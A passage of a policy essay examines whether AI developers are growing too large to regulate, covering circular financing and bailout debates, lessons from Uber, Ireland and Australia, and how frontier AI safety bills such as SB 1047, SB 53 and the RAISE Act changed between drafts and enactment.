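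AI developers should in principle be easier to prosecute than banks, because they have no banking licence to lose. But a convicted developer could lose government contracts, and its share price would probably fall, so a prosecutor might still hesitate, especially after the president publicly defended Nvidia's chief executive. Fines would be a weak substitute for prosecution, since a company as profitable as Nvidia could pay HSBC's penalty from a few days' earnings.

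### AI companies and the standard criteria

In 2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board suggested three main criteria for judging whether a financial institution is systemically important: its size, its connections with other institutions, and how easily others could replace its services.

The AI industry as a whole is clearly large enough to matter. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) puts it at about 3.6 per cent of the American economy, with almost $1 trillion of investment in 2026. The large cloud companies accounted for 10 per cent of new investment-grade bonds, up from under 1 per cent in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. In the IMF scenario it describes, disappointing AI investment and profits would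 leave world output 0.4 per cent lower by 2028, a serious loss but much smaller than the one after 2008. The IMF added that heavy borrowing could make the shock worse.

AI companies are connected in less familiar ways, such as circular financing, in which a company invests in a customer that promises to buy the investor's products. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer borrows another $20 billion and orders $30 billion of chips. The chip maker's order book grows by $30 billion, although it supplied a third of the money itself. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses its investment and any unfilled orders, and the lenders lose whatever they can't recover by selling the chips.

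In October 2026 the IMF examined 14 public deals of this kind made since 2023. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* reports that the deals involved about $300 billion of equity, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised purchases. About $320 billion of the debt was tied to the companies receiving the investment, and the investors had guaranteed some of it. For comparison, Lehman had about $639 billion of assets when it failed. The IMF's three figures measure different things, so adding them together would exaggerate the danger.

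The Bank for International Settlements warned in June that companies disclose the terms of their financing poorly and might pledge the same asset to more than one lender, according to Quartz (2026). If regulators don't know who owes what to whom, they can't easily tell whether one company's failure would spread to others. They had the same problem with mortgage bonds in 2008.

Daniel Horowitz, a conservative columnist at The Blaze who opposes any bailout, wrote that Nvidia's accounts list up to $118 billion of guarantees. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, so losing the full amount would cost it less than two quarters' profit at that rate. But the guarantees would fall due when Nvidia's customers were failing, and its profits would be falling too.

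Some borrowers are much weaker than Nvidia. CoreWeave, a cloud company that Nvidia has invested in, owes about $50 billion. Insuring its debt costs 1,314 basis points, according to Horowitz, or about $1.3 million a year to insure $10 million. HSBC sold about $300 million of loans for a New Mexico data centre at roughly 85 cents on the dollar. Anthropic looks healthier than its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 would suggest. Most of that loss came from accounting charges for shares promised to investors, according to Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026). Its operating loss was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion.

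The IMF has become more worried as borrowing has grown. In October 2025 its chief economist said that investors were mainly funding AI with equity, so a correction need not spread through the financial system, according to Realtid's Swedish news report *IMF*. In April 2026 the IMF still said the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". Its October report cited the case of the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had borrowed heavily to bet on AI. Losses in July forced the fund to sell investments to meet its lenders' demands for more collateral.

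### Customers can switch, but suppliers may not

The comparison with banks is weakest when it comes to how easily customers can switch providers. A customer who loses access to one AI model can often move to another within weeks. In November 2025, Quartz reported that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had ruled out a federal bailout because the United States had "at least 5 major frontier model companies". The investor Steve Eisman, who predicted the mortgage crisis, said that some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost a tenth as much as the leading models, according to Asianet Newsable. Open-weight models are less capable but good enough for many tasks.

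If OpenAI stopped buying computing power, however, the cloud companies and builders that had borrowed to serve it might not find another customer large enough to replace it. Eisman thought an OpenAI bankruptcy would immediately put the American economy into recession, though he did not predict one. He did not expect even a major AI downturn to be as bad as 2008. Competition also helps less if every developer gets into trouble at once, which could happen because the rivals Sacks mentioned rely on many of the same investors and chip suppliers.

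When depositors fear for a bank, they can withdraw their money in hours, and the government has already promised to repay the insured ones. AI companies do not hold insured deposits. Their shareholders can sell to other investors but cannot take their money out of the company. Their bonds usually run for years, so a court has time to reorganise a company's debts while its data centres keep running. The IMF's stress test found that banks would remain "broadly resilient" to an AI-driven market fall combined with higher energy prices and inflation.

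But a government might rescue a company that holds no deposits. In December 2008 the Senate blocked loans to American carmakers. Eight days later President Bush offered General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion from the fund that Congress had created for financial institutions. He did this to protect the carmakers' jobs and suppliers, but a similar rescue of AI companies would protect far fewer employees.

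### The bailout debate

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, endorsed a federal "backstop" for loans to fund the company's expansion. With a government guarantee, lenders would charge less interest because taxpayers would cover some of their losses. Critics saw this as an early request for a bailout, although Friar was proposing help with growth rather than the rescue of a failed company. She retracted the remark in less than a day.

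On 29 October 2026 the Democratic representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies. It rejects emergency lending, capital injections and generous payoffs for executives, and calls for help for workers and retirees instead. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that it also opposes "exceptional regulatory support" for companies and financial institutions that AI losses have brought close to collapse. The resolution has no legal force. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

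That November, Senator Adam Schiff wrote in The Wall Street Journal that "no AI company is too big to fail", and he planned a Senate resolution. Some conservatives agree with the Democrats. The October Townhall column urged Republicans to support the House resolution, arguing that investors examine companies more carefully when they do not expect a bailout.

The column also objected to Sam Altman's offer to give the government a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI, since a part-owner would be more likely to rescue the company. Trump has also suggested taking a stake in Nvidia.

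Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that the rescue of AI companies has already begun. They use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. Their examples include the Securities and Exchange Commission signalling that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements, and the White House calling for limits on liability after cyber incidents. Mint's *You may already be bailing out the AI business* made a similar argument in 2025. "Bailout" is a stretch for measures that also help healthy companies. But liability limits matter for safety, because they weaken the general law that people who favour waiting to regulate AI rely on.

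### Whether the pledge is credible

A government that promises not to rescue an industry may want to break its promise once a crash begins. Suppose letting a company fail would cost the economy $400 billion, while rescuing it would cost taxpayers $100 billion. The rescue looks better unless breaking the promise would do more than $300 billion of harm, perhaps by encouraging reckless borrowing later. Investors can make the same calculation in advance, so they may lend as though the promise did not exist.

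Mian and colleagues found some evidence that politicians can keep such promises. Conservative representatives responded less than others to pressure from constituents and donors in 2008, so their ideology seemed to commit them to opposing intervention even in a severe crisis. But individual legislators' commitments did not bind Congress, and the House passed the bank rescue on its second vote although 108 Republicans still opposed it. Democrats opposed to an AI bailout may also have weaker reasons to hold firm, since they object to rescuing billionaires more than to government intervention, and a crash would hurt pension funds in their own states.

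A statute would be stronger than a resolution. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has not been allowed to use its emergency powers to save a single failing company, as it had done with AIG. It may lend only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, with the Treasury's approval. That restriction would make it hard to rescue OpenAI alone, but it would not prevent help for the market that finances the industry. In 2020 the Federal Reserve bought bonds issued by hundreds of large companies, including Apple, and it could do the same for cloud companies in a panic. Congress can also change the law, as it did in 2008, when it approved the bank rescue 13 days after the Treasury sent its first proposal.

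Governments may also have less money to spend this time. According to the IMF's October report, which Santander quotes, high debt and inflation have left many countries less able to respond than they were for much of the past two decades. This makes a no-bailout promise somewhat more believable, but it would also make a crash more painful.

Bond prices give continuing evidence of whether lenders expect the government to rescue a company. Some of CoreWeave's bonds have yields near 18 per cent. Lenders who expected the government to repay the company's debts would not demand yields that high, so they evidently do not expect a rescue. Those yields are weaker evidence about Nvidia or OpenAI, whose failure would do much more damage.

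A government's pledge not to rescue a company is more credible when the company's failure would do less damage. Measures to limit that damage would have to be in place before a crash. Regulators could require AI companies to disclose their guarantees and purchase commitments, and could limit how much any bank or insurer may lend to the industry. Large developers could write bankruptcy plans that would keep their services running for hospitals and other customers.

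The oversight council could not designate OpenAI or Nvidia under its existing power, which covers only non-bank companies that earn at least 85 per cent of their revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85 per cent of their assets in them. Giving AI companies a systemic-importance status would therefore require a new law. Partial models exist for technology companies that serve the financial sector. In 2019 two Democratic representatives asked the council to consider designating the largest cloud providers because banks rely on them. In November 2025 European regulators named 19 technology companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, as critical suppliers to the financial sector, which brings them under direct oversight.

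The experience of the four designated non-banks is evidence against critics' worry that such a status would show investors which companies the government intends to save. MetLife went to court to escape the label and GE Capital sold most of its business, which they would probably not have done if the label had brought a valuable guarantee. The status might therefore give AI companies a reason to reduce their debts and their connections to other companies. It would not make their models safer, since a developer with plenty of capital can still release a dangerous system.

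## What the technology platforms show

Uber, Airbnb and Facebook are a closer precedent for AI developers than banks are, because they spread before most governments had written rules with them in mind. Banks had supervisors long before any of them became too big to fail. If companies become harder to regulate as they grow, governments should have struggled to control these platforms once they were popular.

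### Growing before the law catches up

Some companies plan to grow first and change the law afterwards. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes businesses built around a plan to get the law changed, and its main example is Uber. Most American cities limited the number of taxis, and New York had added only about 1,000 licences to its original 12,000 in 75 years. Uber started operating anyway, on a generous reading of the law, and in San Francisco it reportedly ignored a demand to stop. It sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. Low fares helped Uber become "too big to ban" because they brought in riders who would complain if politicians took the service away.

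In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which always predicted a 25-minute wait and then directed riders to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. Uber often had an easier time elsewhere. *Uber Über Regulation?*, a study of the 40 largest American cities, found that regulators approved ride-hailing companies in 31 of them (77.5 per cent), although existing interest groups limited this acceptance somewhat.

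New York tried again in 2018. It became the first large American city to cap the number of ride-hailing vehicles, and it set minimum pay for drivers. By then, the city's for-hire fleet had grown from about 63,000 vehicles in 2015 to more than 100,000. The city still had the power to act, but a cap could now only freeze the fleet at its new size.

Barry and Pollman see benefits as well as harms in this strategy. Uber opened up a market that taxi owners had protected for decades, and Barry and Pollman think popular support for a change in the law is usually a sign that it is an improvement. One exception is when the change harms outsiders. If a town relaxes its limits on polluting a river, its residents may welcome the new factory while the towns downstream get the dirty water. They also warn that a company will fix only its own problem. New Jersey's 2015 law on selling cars directly to buyers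 applied only to makers of zero-emission vehicles that had a state licence before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla.

### Proposition 22

California's legislature regulated companies like Uber and Lyft after they had already grown. In 2019 it passed Assembly Bill 5, which made it much harder to treat workers as independent contractors. To do so, a company had to show that a worker was free of its control, did work outside its usual business and had an independent trade. In October 2020 a state appeals court applied the law and ordered Uber and Lyft to stop misclassifying their drivers as contractors.

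The companies had already written an exemption for themselves, Proposition 22, and put it on the ballot for the following month. The Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been spent on California's ballot measure battles* (2020) recorded $58.4 million from Uber, $51.9 million from DoorDash, $48.9 million from Lyft, and another $44.9 million from Instacart and Postmates. Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020) put the supporters' total at $202.9 million and the opponents' at $19.7 million. Proposition 22 was the most expensive ballot measure in the state's history.

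Melley (2020) reported in *Uber, Lyft spend big, win in California vote about drivers* that, besides spending money on the campaign, the companies sent messages to riders and drivers through their apps and threatened to leave California if they lost. Many drivers also wanted to keep choosing their own hours. The measure passed with 58.6 per cent of the vote, and nobody can say how much of that was due to the advertising. Investors evidently valued the result, since both companies' shares rose by more than 10 per cent before trading opened the next morning.

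Proposition 22 is also very hard to change. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths vote in each house (70 of the 80 Assembly members and 35 of the 40 senators), and only in ways that further its purpose. Under the proposition, no change to the contractor rule counts as furthering that purpose, so in practice only another popular vote can alter the rule.

Drivers and a union sued. A judge struck down the whole measure in 2021, and an appeals court restored most of it in 2023. The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the contractor rule in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), but did not decide whether the measure's limits on amendment could stop legislators from giving drivers workers' compensation.

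The appeals court had removed a clause that treated any law letting an organisation represent drivers as an amendment, so the legislature could pass such a law by an ordinary majority. In August 2025 Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition to a bill allowing drivers to unionise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (2025). In exchange, legislators agreed to reduce the insurance the companies had to carry. Bloomberg Government's *California Gig Drivers Can Unionize After Newsom Signs Bill* (2025) reports that up to 800,000 drivers could join a union.

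The legislature and the courts could therefore act against large companies, but the voters overruled them. Companies can appeal to voters this way only where the law lets them put a measure on the ballot. California law does, but US federal law does not.

### When users defend a platform

Culpepper's earlier work explained why business wins when the public pays little attention, but platforms sometimes prefer public attention. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) describes "platform power", which is influence that comes from consumers' attachment to a service. Politicians hesitate to regulate a platform because they expect its users to be angry. This resembles structural power, except that officials fear losing votes rather than investment.

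A monopoly does not have this advantage automatically. Amazon's customers like the company as well as depending on it, whereas people depend on their electricity company but do not love it, and most would welcome a law that kept its prices down. Trust also helped the platforms. In a 2018 survey that Culpepper and Thelen cite, 56 per cent of Americans thought technology companies should restrict false information online even if that limited freedom of information, but only 39 per cent thought the government should.

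Users can stop defending a platform when they discover that its interests conflict with their own. The European Union was already drafting its data-protection law, the GDPR, when Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the large internet companies. The draft had attracted heavy lobbying but little public attention. After the revelations the public took notice, and legislators strengthened the draft considerably.

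Users may also start to think as citizens. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions argued that Uber's fares were low partly because its drivers evaded tax, which pays for the Danish welfare state. The largest union hired a comic actor to star in films as "Poul Uberman", an Uber enthusiast whose mother-in-law lives in a nursing home. The films got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Denmark then tightened its taxi law, and Uber left in 2017.

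It also matters where the users vote. Uber's riders mostly live in the city that regulates it, whereas Airbnb's guests live elsewhere. In New York, hotel unions, hotel owners and tenants joined forces against Airbnb, and its guests could do little to help. The company did better in Brussels, where it could claim to represent travellers from across Europe.

Culpepper and Thelen chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases do not test it. They doubt that angry consumers can restrain platforms for long, because people forget. They expect courts and competition authorities to be the more lasting threat, since judges and regulators do not need users' votes. In 2016, for example, India's telecoms regulator ruled against a free but restricted internet service that Facebook had spent $45 million promoting. Facebook had urged its users to write in, and the regulator complained that the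 company was turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll".

### Ireland's tax base and its privacy regulator

Ireland is a test of economic dependence on a national scale. It attracted American multinationals with a corporation tax rate of 12.5 per cent, and their payments have become a very large share of the state's income. *Corporation Tax* (2026), a report by Revenue, the Irish tax authority, says that foreign-owned multinationals paid 87 per cent of the €32.9 billion in corporation tax collected in 2025, and ten companies paid 56 per cent. The top ten's share was about a third in 2008, according to the economist Cronin (2026) of the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog. The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50% of State's* (2026) reported that those two technology companies and the drug maker Eli Lilly paid almost half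 of all corporation tax in 2024.

Ireland's corporate tax receipts reached €34.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, nearly as much as income tax raised. The government is spending much of this money on everyday services. Without the receipts that the council regards as excess, Ireland would have an underlying deficit of almost €11 billion in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026).

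Ireland also leads enforcement of the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, against many of the same companies. The law gives the main role in each case to the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters, and Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland. Critics have long accused the Irish regulator of going easy on them. Max Schrems's privacy campaign group complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the law took effect in May 2018, and the regulator issued its final decisions in January 2023.

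Other countries' regulators can object to an Irish draft decision, and a European board settles the dispute. The board's interventions led to much larger fines.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

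These differences fit the idea that tax dependence made Ireland lenient, but other explanations are plausible. Any country with that many headquarters would have a long queue of difficult cases. The procedure is slow because dozens of other regulators may comment on each draft decision. The Irish regulator also has to defend its fines in court, so it has reason to be cautious about their size. In the Facebook case, it had a genuine legal disagreement with its counterparts over whether a contract with users could justify personalised advertising.

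By the end of 2025 Ireland had imposed more than €4 billion of fines under the GDPR, more than any other country, although the companies were still contesting most of that sum in court. The largest fines went to Meta and TikTok, while Apple and Microsoft pay the most tax in Ireland. The evidence on privacy is ambiguous, because this pattern could reflect favouritism or the fact that Meta and TikTok depend much more on personal data for their income. Either way, the European board's power to override Ireland matters, because regulators in countries that depend less on these companies can object when the host country is too lenient.

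Tax provides clearer evidence of dependence. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion of unpaid tax from Apple, more than the country's total corporation tax receipts that year. Ireland went to court to avoid receiving the money because it wanted to keep its reputation as a predictable place to invest. It finally lost the case in 2024.

Ireland would have been reluctant to raise its tax on multinationals alone, but in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals must pay at least 15 per cent. A company has less reason to leave over a tax that it would also owe elsewhere. Ireland accepted the new rate after initially holding out, and a Deloitte tax partner quoted by The Irish Times expected it to bring in about €2 billion in 2026.

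### A home government defends its companies

Governments outside the United States must also consider how Washington will respond. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, the first fines under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms. Each fine was less than 0.2 per cent of the company's worldwide annual revenue, though the law allows up to 10 per cent. The White House still called the fines a "novel form of economic extortion".

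In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. He wrote that American technology companies were no longer the "piggy bank" or the "doormat" of the world, presenting the treatment of a few companies as a question of national standing. A week later the EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up a competition fine against Google because he feared it would endanger a tariff agreement, but the Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days. In December it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law, and the United States then barred a former European commissioner and four other Europeans from entering the country.

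Canada gave way to pressure from the United States over its 3 per cent tax on large companies' revenue from digital services. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over it, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. The government had expected the tax to raise several billion dollars over five years, but Canada sells most of its exports to the United States. Britain, by contrast, kept its own 2 per cent digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with Trump that May.

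The pressure on Canada came from exporters of cars, steel and timber, who had nothing to do with the dispute but would have paid for it, so it did not depend on how much Google or Amazon invested there. A country can therefore lose leverage over a foreign company that matters little to its own economy. A government that defends its companies abroad may still pursue them at home. The US Justice Department sued Google, and American courts found in 2024 and 2025 that the company had illegally monopolised online search and parts of the advertising market.

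### Australia

Australia has twice imposed rules on platforms long after they became part of daily life. In 2021 it passed a code to make Google and Facebook pay publishers for news. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine and used its own services to lobby Australians against the law. *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, from the political science site Good Authority, mentions this tactic. Facebook blocked news for about a week, and its filter also removed pages belonging to health and emergency services. The government made some concessions and passed the law, and both companies signed deals with publishers. But the government never applied the code's compulsory terms to either company, and in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals.

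The second rule is stricter. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The companies objected but complied, and the government said in January 2026 that they had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. That figure does not measure how many children opened new accounts.

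Australia's rule took accounts away from people too young to vote, and most of their parents, who could vote, approved. Airbnb faced a similar split between users and voters in New York, where tenants and hotel workers had more votes than its guests.

### What carries over to AI

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some are strongly attached to them. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, complaints from users persuaded the company to restore it for paying customers within days. A government that banned a popular chatbot could expect similar anger. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, when the service was four months old, and lifted the block after OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check. A block would be harder to sustain now that people use chatbots for schoolwork, jobs and medical questions.

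Pew's surveys suggest that people trust AI companies less than they trusted the technology platforms in 2018. But public dislike may matter less than it seems. Culpepper and Thelen cite research on the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but give it up for a small saving or some convenience. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still object to losing the AI assistant that writes her letters.

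Users would have much less reason to defend a company against a safety test. Uber's riders could imagine waiting 25 minutes for a car, but a rule that delays an unreleased model by a month takes away nothing people already have, though the developer might persuade them that their current service will suffer. Users' support is also poor evidence that a frontier model is safe, because the victims of a cyber attack may never have used the model that carried it out. They are in the same position as Barry and Pollman's towns downstream.

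Business customers weaken the comparison further. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and other developers sell to them too. A bank that has built its customer service on a model will not sign a petition in an app, but it has lawyers, a trade association and a much larger stake than any individual user, so by Olson's reasoning it is more likely to lobby. It might not lobby for the developer, however, because it could want lower prices, the freedom to switch suppliers and independent proof that the model is safe, since its own regulator will hold it responsible for mistakes. Developers can count on such customers to oppose a sudden ban, but not necessarily to oppose testing.

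## What happened to AI rules while the industry grew

The main bills on frontier AI since 2023 have called for developers to test their models, disclose the results, or both. These demands are modest, so a government that could not impose them would have lost a great deal of leverage. The industry grew into a large part of the American stock market over the same years, so the record is a direct but short test of how growth affects regulation.

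### What each position predicts

If governments lose leverage as AI companies grow, later rules should be weaker than earlier ones, and bills should lose their strictest clauses before they become law. Governments with the most AI investment at stake should be the first to weaken their rules. If growth prompts regulation instead, legislatures should pass more rules over time, and companies should do worst in the votes that attract the most attention.

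Advocates of waiting mainly predict that early laws will be poor. Dickinson describes a cycle, from the printing press to video games, in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation. He expects laws written in the fearful stage to favour large firms and to become hard to update. In his view, general law should deal with most harms in the meantime.

### The 2023 order and California's veto

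President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry in emergencies. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to release anything. The Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The election explains the order's end better than the industry's size does, because one president can cancel another's order in a day. The government's testing institute survived the change of president and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

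In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. It also would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Nancy Pelosi and other Californian Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Anthropic concluded, after amendments it had requested, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

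Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. That remark looks like an example of structural power, although Newsom also signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the same few weeks.

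### Congress refuses to block the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican governors and attorneys general had campaigned against it alongside Democrats. The vote makes the industry's defeat look bigger than it was, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. In December Congress also left preemption of state AI laws out of its defence bill.

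On 11 December 2025, Trump acted alone in ordering the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also denied part of a federal broadband fund to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". It did not cancel any state law, since only Congress, a court or a federal rule backed by a statute can do that.

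It may still have discouraged some legislators. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate in February 2026 to oppose Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia, a Republican who has since won his state Senate race, plans to bring it back.

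### What the drafts lost

Two laws can be compared directly with what legislators first wanted. Exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same author, Scott Wiener. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
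|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Prohibits release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time limit for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
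| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The biggest loss was the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, a court could have decided that a developer had taken such a risk. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, so a company can comply by writing an undemanding plan and keeping to it. SB 53 also dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement.

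Penalties fell just as steeply. If the computing power for a model cost $500 million, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $50 million, which is fifty times the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. A company with $10 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

Both states kept the requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents. SB 53 also kept whistleblower protections and added a requirement that companies send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers. The laws forbid very little, but they increase the government's ability to regulate by giving officials information they would otherwise have to request.

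Whether these changes improved the law or gave in to the industry depends partly on the clause. Leicht's objection to regulating too early applies better to the release ban, under which courts had to judge dangers that had not yet appeared, than to the penalties. The 90 per cent cut to New York's fines is hard to explain except as a way to make the law easier for the industry to accept.

### Europe's powers and delays

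The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy tried unsuccessfully to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, report incidents and secure their models against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order it off the market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue.

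Separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin on the same day. An amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. Dozens of European companies had asked for a pause, and the technical standards were late.

Nearly all the companies subject to the rules on general-purpose models are large foreign developers, while the postponed duties fall on thousands of businesses across Europe that build or use AI. Callander counts the businesses that use a technology as part of its political weight, and here they seem to have had more influence than the developers. The delay shows that a government can lose some control over how a technology is used while keeping its power over the companies that make it.

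### The states in 2026

Illinois followed California and New York with SB 315, which restored some of what SB 53 had lost. In a July 2026 post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, writes that California established disclosure requirements, New York showed that another state could adopt the same approach, and Illinois required independent verification of the main disclosures.

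On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system for independent evaluators and AI auditors, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Neither law restores the release ban, but California now has rules for the profession that would carry out audits if a later law required them.

Not every state moved towards stricter rules. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on the use of AI in important decisions, and legislators delayed it once. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department then sued over the law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with one based on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy and civil liberties advocacy group, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Connecticut adopted stricter rules that spring. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech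 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked for a veto.

States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or nearly 12 per cent, by the association's count. These bills cover subjects from deepfakes to school policy, so the totals overstate how much law frontier developers face. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the 2025–2026 Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm.

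### Accords, subpoenas and informal pressure

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. These resemble the duties in the state laws, but nobody can sue a company for breaking the promise.

Trump also signed an executive order that day creating a federal "Super Intelligence Force". The Justice Department then set up its own task force to work with it, and merged the group formed to sue states into that task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the department task force's duties, which include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".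 If the task force asks, prosecutors should also notify it before they bring charges in an AI case. The purpose may only be to avoid duplicated work, but the notice gives political appointees an early chance to object to a prosecution.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted both for and against AI companies. In July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, citing Colorado's as an example. By the end of September an official had confirmed that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and it had sent civil subpoenas. A subpoena requires a company to hand over documents but not to change a model, so the investigation is evidence that the commission has legal authority it has only begun to use.

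The federal government may also have had informal control over releases. *What Should Be Done*, a commentator's essay in Hyperdimensional, argued that officials would in effect block the public release of any model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos until the government had a safety standard. If they did, the block did not last or did not cover every version, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

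States used general law more forcefully. On 14 October eight attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Their central claim is that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). Dickinson would see this as existing law working. But the lawsuits concern a product already on sale, and the states filed them only after the alleged harm.

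### Preemption in December 2026

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives an official that power.

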